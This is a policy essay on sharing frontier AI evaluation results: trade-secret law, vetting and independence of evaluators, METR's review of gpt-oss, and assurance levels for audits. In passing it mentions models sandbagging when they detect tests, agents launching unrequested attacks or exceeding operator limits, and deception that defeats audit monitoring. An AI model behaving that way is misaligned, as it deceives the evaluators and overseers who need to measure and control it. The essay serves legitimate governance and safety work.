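A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Publishing the information permanently ends this protection, but giving it to an official who must keep it confidential normally does not. Before a developer shares an elicitation method, its lawyers need to know whether the recipient has a duty of confidentiality and whether someone else could get the document through a public-records request.

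In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about safety data that a pesticide maker had given to the government, the US Supreme Court held that disclosure of a trade secret could entitle the company to compensation if the law had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data. The company had no such claim if the law at that time allowed disclosure. A developer is therefore much safer with a guarantee in a statute than with an official's assurance that its report will probably stay private.

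Federal agencies such as CAISI are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In 2019, the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that commercial information counts as confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The nondisclosure terms in a testing agreement help meet that test. The exemption covers information that the government obtains from someone else, so it less clearly covers a score from CAISI's own tests. To withhold such a score, the government might have to rely on another ground, such as classification.

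State law can be riskier for a developer that wants to share more than required. California's exemption from public disclosure covers only particular kinds of report. A company that volunteered its complete hacking evaluation results to the Office of Emergency Services would have to rely on the general exemptions in the Public Records Act, and might have to argue in court that they apply. A cautious lawyer would advise it to send only the required summary.

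Developers' reports could also become public in the EU, where a 2001 regulation lets people ask the Commission for its documents. The Commission refuses if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. Article 78 strengthens the case for refusal, but a developer can't rule out a court finding such an interest in the disclosure of a report about a dangerous model.

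### Does confidentiality produce better reports?

Supporters of confidentiality argue that it makes companies more candid. A company has a reason to remove every doubtful result from its report if it expects rivals, journalists and claimants' lawyers to read it. If only the AI Office will read the report, the company can admit that a test was rushed or that a safeguard failed in one trial out of ten.

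Events in summer 2026 offer some evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their hacking incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But because both companies did go public, the private briefings don't show that secrecy made them franker. Hardwareluxx, citing Euronews, reports that the Commission found the voluntary information insufficient. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the "RubyGems" security incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the Act doesn't make it entirely clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

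A confidential channel was available, so fear of publicity cannot fully explain these gaps. Fear of punishment may explain more, because the AI Office both reads the reports and investigates the companies that write them. Samwald and colleagues state in the Code that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this is much weaker than the protection from penalties American airlines get for the flight data they share.

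Critics answer that confidentiality also hides poor work. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 weakens scrutiny by regulators and proposes enforceable access on confidential terms. The criticism seems stronger for scrutiny by those outside the AI Office, since the AI Office can already demand the information. Independent researchers see only the summary, so the AI Office has to spot an easy test or weak elicitation on its own. The AI Office added 38 staff in 2026, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and Virkkunen has said the models are becoming harder to evaluate.

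California's rules partly address this problem by barring developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requiring them to give a reason for each redaction, so readers at least know that something is missing. The Code does not require developers to explain what they removed from their public summaries. Even in California, a developer can accurately describe a weak test without breaking the law, and nobody has to approve its redactions in advance.

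A European ruling on credit scores suggests a way to limit developers' control over what stays confidential. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a company invoked trade secrets when a customer asked how software had judged her creditworthiness. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that the company must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The AI Office could play the same role for Model Reports, since it already receives the full text and could compare it with the public summary. Developers would keep the protection that makes them willing to write frankly, but they would no longer have the final say on what counts as sensitive. The Office might still be too cautious, because officials would be blamed for releasing a dangerous detail but probably very little for approving an unnecessary cut.

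## Deciding who is trusted to receive results

Legislators can name a regulator as the recipient of a developer's reports, but it is harder to decide which outside evaluators, researchers and customers should see the sensitive parts. The Frontier Model Forum has no procedure for admitting anyone to its "trusted networks", and the American order on early access does not define its "other trusted partners".

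### What a recipient has to show

A recipient may have to pass five tests: technical competence, independence, security, nationality or legal jurisdiction, and a need for the information. Passing one proves little about the others. A university virologist may be competent and independent but keep her files on a laptop that is easy to hack.

Applicants usually show competence with degrees, publications and past work. A strong record in one field can mislead in another, because an expert on hacking may miss an obvious flaw in a biology test. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes proficiency tests like those in forensic science. Examiners would give evaluators cases with known answers, disguised as ordinary work where possible. Nobody yet certifies AI evaluators this way. A good score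 would show only that someone can apply a method properly, and the method may still measure danger poorly.

Evidence of a recipient's independence includes their shareholdings, sources of income and recent employers. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. An evaluator with no such ties may still lack independence because they hope to work for the company.

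An inspector can check the security of a recipient's buildings, computer networks and staff, but the result describes the recipient only on the day of the inspection. Even an agency that vets people can fail to protect its records. In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen data on 21.5 million people from its background-check files.

Jurisdiction matters because a government can order people and companies under its laws to hand over information. Evidence of which governments could do this includes where an organisation is registered, who owns it, where it stores data and which citizenships its staff hold. The Future of Life Institute reports that an academy under a Chinese ministry has tested models from the Chinese developer Z.ai. An American developer would probably refuse to show that academy a jailbreak, however good its scientists are. But citizenship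 is not a precise measure of whether an individual is reliable. Jack Teixeira, who leaked American military secrets to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023, was a US citizen with a top-secret clearance.

Teixeira worked in computer support and had no need to read the intelligence he leaked. An evaluator can show need by explaining which test or decision depends on the information. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write a plan before testing, stating the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence required. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which researchers who want data from large online platforms must show that their request is necessary and proportionate. A regulator, not the platform, approves the researchers. Applicants can still exaggerate their need by making their question very broad.

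### Contracts, clearances and accreditation

A confidentiality agreement is usually the quickest legal tool, and a developer can tailor it to a single document. But once a jailbreak leaks, a court cannot make it secret again. The developer also tends to write the terms and may use them to suppress an unwelcome finding.

A security clearance records a government's judgement that a person can keep secrets, after checks on matters such as debts, criminal record and foreign contacts. It is not evidence of skill in testing AI. In the United States, applicants normally have to be citizens and need a sponsor, such as a federal agency or a contractor that already does classified work. A small non-profit with foreign staff may be unable to get clearances for the people who know a model best.

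Laboratory accreditation confirms that an organisation can carry out named types of test correctly. An accreditation body inspects the laboratory against the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. This works well for measuring lead in drinking water, where the method changes little from year to year. An AI evaluator may have to rebuild its hacking test for each generation of models, and its accreditation may not cover the new version. Another standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers bodies that audit a company's system for managing AI, which is different from testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

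Registers and licences are newer in this field. A register lists who does a job and gives the public somewhere to complain. A licence, or "designation", means an authority has examined the applicant first. On September 9, 2026, California enacted one law on registers and another on licences.

### Who sets the bar today

In the EU, developers mostly judge evaluators themselves. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, signatories of the Code of Practice must use independent external evaluators who have relevant academic or professional expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Signatories are exempt if they have already shown that the model is comparably safe, or if they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. A developer that sets very strict security requirements might therefore find no suitable evaluators and qualify for the exemption.

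California's register of AI auditors opens by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit checks the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so an ordinary test of a model's hacking ability may not count as one. Auditors must submit their certifications, a description of their services in no more than 500 words, and their standard procedure with any trade secrets removed. The agency must state prominently that registration is not an endorsement. The law does not require it to test auditors' competence, so a bank should not treat a registration number as proof of skill.

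The companion law, SB 813, creates a designation for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish its criteria by January 1, 2028, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Applicants must document their qualifications and name the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also consider how applicants manage conflicts of interest and whether they are free from the assessed company's control. The working groups that advise on the criteria must include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the technology but will help decide who is fit to inspect their employers.

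The legislature weakened SB 813 considerably before passing it. In an early version, the attorney general would have designated the IVOs, and courts would have presumed that a developer sued over harm from a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that applicants would also have audited their own independence. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in court but not conclusive, and no developer has to undergo one. Amendments in August removed a planned safety commission. The software industry group BSA welcomed the amendments but still called a state framework for IVOs premature.

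The table sets these rules beside three other American measures that Kalkar and colleagues describe.

| Rule | Must developers hire an outside evaluator? | Who vets the evaluator? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories must, with exceptions | The developer |
| California AB 1405 | No | No examination required; the state can act on complaints |
| California SB 813 | No | Government Operations Agency |
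| Connecticut HB 5222, a pilot with up to five IVOs | No | Department of Consumer Protection |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, every year from 2028 | The law names no authority |
| FRONTIER AI Act, a bill in Congress | Very large developers, every six months | Department of Commerce |

Laws and bills generally either require developers to hire an evaluator or have officials vet evaluators in advance. Only the federal bill does both, by requiring developers to hire a licensed evaluator. Illinois requires auditors to be competent and financially independent but leaves it unclear who will check.

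The Dubai International Financial Centre, a business district with its own commercial laws, uses accreditation for a narrower purpose. Regulation 10 of its data protection rules lets the centre's data protection commissioner set audit and certification requirements for AI systems that process personal data in high-risk ways, and the centre accredits bodies to issue the certificates. Companies that need a certificate give those bodies steady work. But because the scheme is about personal data, an accredited body may have no expertise in biological weapons.

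Accreditation also achieves little if nobody has to act on the findings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers places with no frontier developer of their own. Almost none of the evaluation bodies there had the power to act on their findings, and only the EU imposed a binding evaluation duty on model developers.

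### The evaluator's independence

A developer that chooses its evaluator, pays it and gives it access can punish an unwelcome finding by hiring someone else next time, or by offering less time and a more restricted version of the model. The developer may never have to do so, because the evaluator can foresee the consequences. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling. A bank that failed to get the top rating from one agency could go to another, and ratings stopped reflecting risk.

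Developers had a great deal of control over outside testing in late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind paid its outside testers, did not name them individually and wrote the reports itself. xAI also withheld its testers' names. OpenAI had the final say over which outside test results its system cards included, and evaluators needed its approval to publish work done before a model's release. Much of this information comes from the companies' own survey answers, so the institute may not have been able to see how the terms worked in practice.

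Evaluators sometimes publicly criticize developers they rely on for access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim (METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report. Anthropic still gave METR employee-level access that October. METR's refusal of payment may help explain its frankness. But this is one published case, and outsiders can't count the criticisms that other evaluators softened or dropped.

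In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Disclosure warns readers about a conflict without removing it. Cooling-off periods remove some of the temptation, but they also exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best.

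California's AB 1405 imposes a cooling-off period only on people who move from a company to its auditor. The auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who had material responsibility for the matter at the company in the previous 12 months. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the company for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only bars the individuals involved from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. Both AB 1405 and SB 813, also a California law, let the company pay its auditor or evaluator. SB 813 bars payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator may still want the company to hire it again the next year.

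Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law has restricted financial auditors since 2002. Anthropic's new partner for embedded evaluation, Accenture, is a consulting firm, so under this rule it could not both advise and evaluate Anthropic.

The main proposed remedy is a pooled fund. Developers would pay compulsory fees into it, and an administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of work. The developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or lack of skill, but could not choose a replacement.

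An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors, supports the idea. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked a sample of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. The researchers changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much the payment alone mattered.

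An AI evaluator needs the developer's help for almost everything, unlike a pollution auditor, who can put a probe in a chimney. A fund alone would not stop a developer from giving the assigned evaluator only four days with a heavily filtered model. Kalkar and colleagues therefore add an arbitration authority that could order access. They would also let evaluators report that the evidence was insufficient, so that a developer could not pass by withholding evidence.

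The fund would need legislation because a voluntary version would depend on the companies' goodwill. The trust through which Meta finances its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, depends on Meta's goodwill in the same way. If most evaluators came to depend on one fund, they might try to please its administrator instead of the companies.

### Whether developers can trust governments

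Developers also have reason to vet the officials who receive their results. Leaks are the easiest risk to assess, because a developer can ask about the same controls it would demand of a private evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues would hold regulators and courts that receive full findings to the same security standards as IVOs.

Misuse is harder to detect. An intelligence agency that learns how to get the best hacking performance out of a model could use the same method in its own attacks. The developer can ask the agency to promise to use the material only for safety work, but it cannot inspect secret operations to check. Giving the method to a civilian tester and passing only the conclusions to the agency would be safer, although the American system gives the NSA a leading role.

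A government might also time or word a finding to hurt a company it dislikes. The ousting of CAISI's director, a former Anthropic employee, gave developers reason to worry about this. They should look for a director with a fixed term, criteria published before any test, and the same form of report for every company. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to insulate the body that designates IVOs from political shifts. But this would also make it harder for elected politicians to correct a body that had grown too close to the industry.

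However, a developer's distrust cannot be sufficient grounds for withholding results, or any company could avoid scrutiny by calling its regulator insecure. Kalkar and colleagues propose a procedure for disputes with IVOs in which a company that objects to a request has to offer an alternative, and the arbitration authority decides whether it is good enough. Regulators could use the same procedure. For example, a developer worried about how the AI Office stores transcripts could offer a supervised reading room, and a third party would judge whether that was adequate.

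### How strict to be

If each recipient of a document has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with five recipients and 33% with 20. But extra readers also make it more likely that someone will find a flaw in the test. If each reader has a 20% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one does is about 67% with five readers and 99% with 20.

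Those invented figures make the small group look better than it should, because people who pass the same strict vetting probably think alike. Kalkar and colleagues describe a pool of qualified evaluators that is already small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They cite a warning from the Center for Democracy and Technology that shared friends and ideas about risk could produce a "monoculture". Five evaluators who all trained at the same two companies may overlook the same flaw.

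Strict vetting also favours established firms, which can spread the cost over many clients. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for running an earlier version of the register. If 50 auditors covered that through fees, each would pay between $100,000 and $200,000 a year. A global accounting firm could easily afford this, but it could put a five-person laboratory out of business. The final law caps fees at the reasonable cost of running the scheme and does not promise small firms a discount. It also lets licensed accountants satisfy its independence and competence rules by following their own profession's standards. This avoids duplicate regulation, but a licence to audit company accounts is weak evidence that someone can judge a virology test.

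Narrower approvals would reduce the burden on evaluators. Under the scheme Kalkar and colleagues propose, approval to assess AI classroom tutors would not cover hacking tests, and specialists could work in a consortium with one accountable leader. A small evaluator could show written procedures and declarations of interest instead of employing a compliance department. Brundage and colleagues likewise want several tiers of certification for auditors, with endorsements for specialties, and a separate scale of AI Assurance Levels for audits.

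Developers can also match the vetting to the disclosure tier. A signed agreement may be enough for a reader who wants the average scores from an uplift study. Access to a working jailbreak justifies background checks and a room where nobody can copy files.

### When to withdraw trust

SB 813 lists the grounds that California's agency must consider when it writes its rules for suspending or ending a designation: failure to follow standards, material misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the organisation's integrity, objectivity or competence. The list does not include unwelcome findings, whereas a developer may be able to end access under a private contract for almost any reason.

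A developer that discovers a leak should be able to stop sending documents at once. Someone outside the company should then quickly decide whether the suspension stands. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the developer is protecting security or punishing the recipient. Brundage and colleagues favour a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation under standards approved by the government. It would resemble the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

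Kalkar and colleagues suggest graded penalties. The oversight body would review a random sample of evaluations, the most consequential ones, and those that drew credible complaints. An evaluator would get a deadline to correct a minor fault and would have to repeat unsupported analysis at its own expense. An evaluator with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and have its designation reviewed.

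AB 1405 gives an auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest removal from the register. That is fair for paperwork errors but too slow for an auditor who is leaking jailbreaks, and the law has no provision for suspending the auditor in the meantime. It protects auditors' employees who report violations, which matters because outsiders will rarely see misconduct in a confidential audit. Complaints against licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board, whose investigators may know little about AI.

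Honest accidents need different treatment from concealment. UK AISI published an account of its own mistakes after its test agents targeted real software projects in July 2026. A private evaluator that had the same accident could lose its designation under a strict reading of California's cybersecurity ground for removal. Other evaluators would then have a strong reason to hide their accidents. Covering up a failure, or repeating one after a warning, is a better reason to remove an evaluator.

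A developer that stops trusting a government can leave a voluntary testing agreement, but it can't lawfully ignore a binding request from the EU's AI Office and would have to challenge it in court. Either step mainly protects future results. People who have read earlier results will still know what was in them after the files are deleted, so the developer should treat any unpatched jailbreak it shared with that recipient as compromised and repair it first.

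## When one body may rely on another's assessment

A body cleared to read an evaluation result must still decide how much of its own work the result can replace. Repeating a serious evaluation takes money, specialists and access to the model. METR's time-horizon measurement alone needs about 1,000 runs. Most regulators and customers will therefore rely on someone else's assessment, either by reusing another body's data or by agreeing to accept its future verdicts.

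### Four degrees of reliance

The most cautious course is for a body to draw its own conclusions from another's raw data. A regulator that had METR's transcripts for GPT-5.6 Sol could decide which runs involved cheating and recalculate the time horizon. It would need every transcript, a record of the settings, and staff who could analyse them. Its analysis could correct a poor scoring rule, but it couldn't show what the model would have done with better prompts or tools.

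A method review requires more trust because the reviewer checks whether the test was well designed and whether the evidence supports the conclusion, but accepts that the developer ran the test as described. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a reviewer may need the test specifications, scoring rules and statistical methods, along with expertise in both testing and the dangerous subject. The reviewer might notice that a test of pathogen knowledge measures only ordinary microbiology, but would miss a software bug that appears only when the test runs. Replication, in which an outsider runs the test again, could catch the bug, but it may require a nearly identical model and the exact prompts, which are often hard to get.

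Public documents are a poor basis for a method review. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three of the most detailed safety reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each contained useful details that the other two lacked.

A body can also adopt another's conclusion, such as "below the danger threshold", and act on it. This is sound only if the assessor asked the same question and used a suitable threshold. METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for self-improvement, but a Californian official could not infer from this whether the model could help a hacker cause a billion dollars of damage. The assessor must also have been competent and free to report bad news, and nothing important can have changed since the test.

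Under mutual recognition, two authorities agree in advance to accept each other's assessments, including future ones. Each has to trust the other's procedures and staff as well as its individual reports. This requires a common standard, regular checks on each other's work, prompt warning when an assessment turns out to be wrong, and a right to refuse an assessment in exceptional cases. The British and American institutes have tested models jointly, but that does not commit either to accept the other's future results.

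### Whether the test fits the decision

Another body's conclusion is useful only if the model, settings and elicitation it assessed match the case it is being applied to. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways this can go wrong. An auditor may examine a company's best-known product while an internal tool with wider permissions is riskier. The company may keep the same model but add a tool or loosen a filter after the audit. A model that refuses dangerous requests in a chat may still help with them when software links many of its answers into a longer task. An auditor who tests only the public interface may miss weak protection of the model's weights, which could let a thief steal the model and run it without the company's filters.

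Which test settings count as a match depends on the question the relying body is asking. UK AISI had switched off GPT-6 Astra's filters when it measured a 29.2% rate of unrequested attacks. That figure helps to judge what the model might do if its filters failed, but a bank that buys the filtered product can't adopt it as that product's rate.

How hard testers tried to elicit a dangerous ability matters more when they report not finding one. If they find one with little effort, other bodies can rely on the finding, because further effort would not make the ability disappear. Other bodies should rely on a reassuring result only if the testers tried at least as hard as a likely attacker would, which for an open-weight model includes retraining it.

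The assessment must also match the setting where people will use the model. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue this about AI systems that make claims about people, such as diagnoses. A system may reliably detect a diabetic eye disease in photographs, but a clinic needs further evidence before letting it guide treatment. They would permit reliance only within the scope the evidence supports.

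A body that adopts an AI evaluation could state in its decision which version, tools and filters the evaluation covered. Brundage and colleagues go further and want audit findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Because it could not withdraw them later, it first tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger one. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained that model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For hacking, they used puzzles in which a player breaks into a program to find hidden text. The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, which OpenAI rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. This result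 contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI asked outside reviewers METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to assess the method and results instead of repeating the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the experiments needed infrastructure and expertise that are rare outside the major AI companies. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), SecureBio also ran its own biology tests on a retrained version of the model and found it less reliable than o3. But readers still have to take OpenAI's word that it trained the model about as well as a determined attacker could.

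The reviewers got an early draft of the paper, transcripts, private details of the training data and an hour to question the paper's authors. METR (2025) reports that the transcripts and the draft's preliminary results came from another OpenAI model, o4-mini. OpenAI later ran the experiments on gpt-oss-120b, the model it was about to release, taking the reviewers' advice into account. This was a good time to find flaws in the design, but it meant that the reviewers first judged the method on a different model. METR later read the published paper.

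METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, which tests troubleshooting of laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could have changed the overall verdict. An earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance. OpenAI fixed it and reran all the models. It also trained gpt-oss on protocols with deliberate errors, so that the model would practise troubleshooting, and built a new test from 52 unpublished protocols. The retrained model scored below the expert thresholds on both tests.

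These changes made the conclusion more credible, even though METR had not rerun the experiments. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22 recommendations it received, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked urgent. It declined, for example, to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best one, because it had tried this elsewhere and expected little extra gain.

OpenAI and METR disagree about how much of METR's advice the company took. METR reports that OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's own table comes to eight. The more important disagreement is over METR's urgent recommendation for clear criteria for deciding that a model reaches "High". OpenAI lists it as implemented, but METR rates it as only partly addressed. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not share the thresholds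 or the reasons for them.

A regulator could rely on METR's finding that OpenAI had largely fixed the urgent problems with its method, but not on METR to confirm that the model was below the threshold, which METR never saw. The review also had a narrow scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR about attackers with more resources than its scenario assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and then releases the new weights. METR also did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

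A nondisclosure agreement required METR to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its account. OpenAI asked METR to remove a comparison of the paper's draft and final versions because it treats drafts as confidential. METR says its conclusions did not change, but a second body checking how OpenAI had responded to the advice on thresholds would have lost useful evidence.

### What a second opinion is worth

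The value of another assessment depends on how much new evidence it contains. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous. A dangerous model passes a certain test 20% of the time, and a safe one passes 95% of the time.

After one test, 20 dangerous models and 855 safe ones pass, so the chance that a model that passed is dangerous is 20 out of 875, or about 2.3%. If a second body runs an equally good, independent test on those models, about four dangerous models and about 812 safe ones pass again. The chance that a model that passed both tests is dangerous is then about 0.5%.

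If the second body only reads the first report and agrees with it, it cannot catch any of the remaining 20 dangerous models. The model now has two approvals, but the chance that it is dangerous is still 2.3%. A bank that sees five government endorsements may be relying on a single test.

Many real cases fall between these two. The second body may run its own test but use the same prompting software and make the same mistakes. If a dangerous model that passed the first test has a 60% chance of passing the second, 12 of the 20 pass both tests.

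| What has happened | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| No test | 10% |
| One pass | 2.3% |
| One pass, which a second body adopts | 2.3% |
| Two passes, with a shared blind spot | 1.5% |
| Two independent passes | 0.5% |

Tests run by separate organisations can fail in the same way. Some models may underperform on purpose when they detect an evaluation, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hides its abilities from one evaluator will probably hide them from the next, unless the second uses a different method. The Frontier Model Forum has a separate category, "robustness" assessments, for those in which outsiders choose their own methods. A second body with a limited budget will often learn more by using a different method than by repeating the first test, though only repetition can show whether the original team made a mistake in running it.

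In this calculation, a method review helps the reader interpret the first pass rather than adding a second. Suppose the reader doesn't know whether dangerous models pass the test 20% or 60% of the time and considers the two rates equally likely. One pass then leaves a 4.5% chance that the model is dangerous. If a reviewer finds that the rate is 20%, that chance drops to 2.3%. If the reviewer finds that it is 60%, the chance rises to 6.6%.

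An assessment also becomes less reliable when the model on sale differs from the one tested. If the company has since added tools that make the model more dangerous, the old test might miss 70% of dangerous models, and a pass would lower the risk only to 7.6%.

The same figures suggest that bodies should be readier to rely on a failed test than on a pass. A model that fails the first test has a 64% chance of being dangerous, since 80 of the 125 models that fail are dangerous. A regulator that relies on the failure and delays the model will be wrong about a third of the time, but it can correct that error with another test. If it relies on a false pass for an open-weight model, it can't undo the release.

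### The AI Assurance Levels

A reader who wants to adopt a conclusion needs some idea of how likely the assessment was to catch a problem. In their January 2026 paper on auditing, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to communicate this likelihood. The level describes confidence in the conclusion, so an auditor could find with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. Brundage and colleagues do not settle which decisions need which level, so the last column below gives a cautious reading.

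| Level | What the auditor does | What the auditor can miss | Reliance it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months, with filters on and off, and reads some internal documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; systems the company doesn't mention; any deliberate concealment | Evidence for one's own decision; adoption for low-stakes uses of that system |
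| AAL-2, moderate | Spends months reproducing a sample of the company's tests, interviewing staff and checking that the audited model is the deployed one | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Adoption of a conclusion about a particular release |
| AAL-3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models and authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Continuing reliance on findings about the whole company; recognition between friendly authorities |
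| AAL-4, very high | Verifies continuously, with several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Recognition between governments that expect each other to cheat |

The most important change comes between AAL-1 and AAL-2. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them. They might conclude, for example, that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion covers only what was examined in those three weeks, and a regulator that adopts it also relies on an evaluation with those gaps. At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence, so they can discover that a company picked its most flattering results or did not follow its own release procedure. They still assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively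 deceiving them.

An AAL-3 audit would remove most of those assumptions, but Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would still not rely on one when the stakes were very high. They designed AAL-4 for such parties and give the example of the United States and China verifying an agreement on basic safety standards.

Brundage and colleagues give very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2 and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year if companies and auditors invested in secure access and common methods. They thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with significant investment.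 Anthropic's decision in October to give METR employee-level access brings AAL-2 closer, but an audit at that level would also require METR to reproduce some of the company's tests and check the deployed model.

METR's review of gpt-oss does not fit neatly into any level of the scale. METR saw details of the training data that an AAL-1 auditor might not, but it reviewed tests that OpenAI had run. A label such as "AAL-1" could therefore lead a reader to think, wrongly, that METR had tested the model. A recipient should ask for both the level and a description of the work.

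### Rules that already permit reliance

California's SB 53 lets a developer meet the state's duty to report critical safety incidents by following a federal standard instead. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. The developer must declare that it will follow the designated standard, and if it then breaks that standard, it also violates state law.

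This rule covers incident reports and does not let a developer substitute federal test results for its public report on a new model. The federal standard also need not require a report to California, so the state could depend on the federal government for news of an incident. The federal guidance of October 2026 on control incidents would probably not qualify as it stands, because it concerns agents that exceed their operator's limits, whereas SB 53 also covers theft of a model's weights that results in death or injury.

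The EU's Code of Practice permits reliance on an earlier assessment of a different model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a model is exempt from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. The test requires, in part, that the model score comparably on benchmarks and that the company know of no difference in the new model's design, tools or safeguards that is likely to increase the risk. The Future of Life Institute says models that qualify as "similarly safe or safer" also need no public summary.

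The exemption from outside evaluation makes sense for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, because a second full evaluation would take up scarce experts' time and probably find nothing new. The exemption is riskier for a model that scores the same on short tests but can work unattended for much longer. The developer makes the comparison itself, and no outside evaluator has to look at the new model in these cases. The AI Office could reduce this risk by asking for the comparison and testing a few exempt models. It should also watch for long chains of comparisons, because small differences between successive models may add up to a large difference from the one that outsiders tested.

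### How medicines and security products managed it

The EU and the United States recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but they took a long time to reach that point. They signed a first agreement in 1998 but never fully implemented its section on medicines. Before a revised version took effect in November 2017, American officials spent several years observing how European countries audited one another's inspectors. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assessed each country separately and did not accept the last of the 28 members until July 2019.

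This was possible because both sides had detailed and similar rules for manufacturing, inspectors could read each other's reports, and factories change slowly enough for last year's inspection to remain informative. Both governments also saved money, because they could send their inspectors to factories in countries whose authorities they trusted less. Either side may still inspect a factory itself if it has a reason to.

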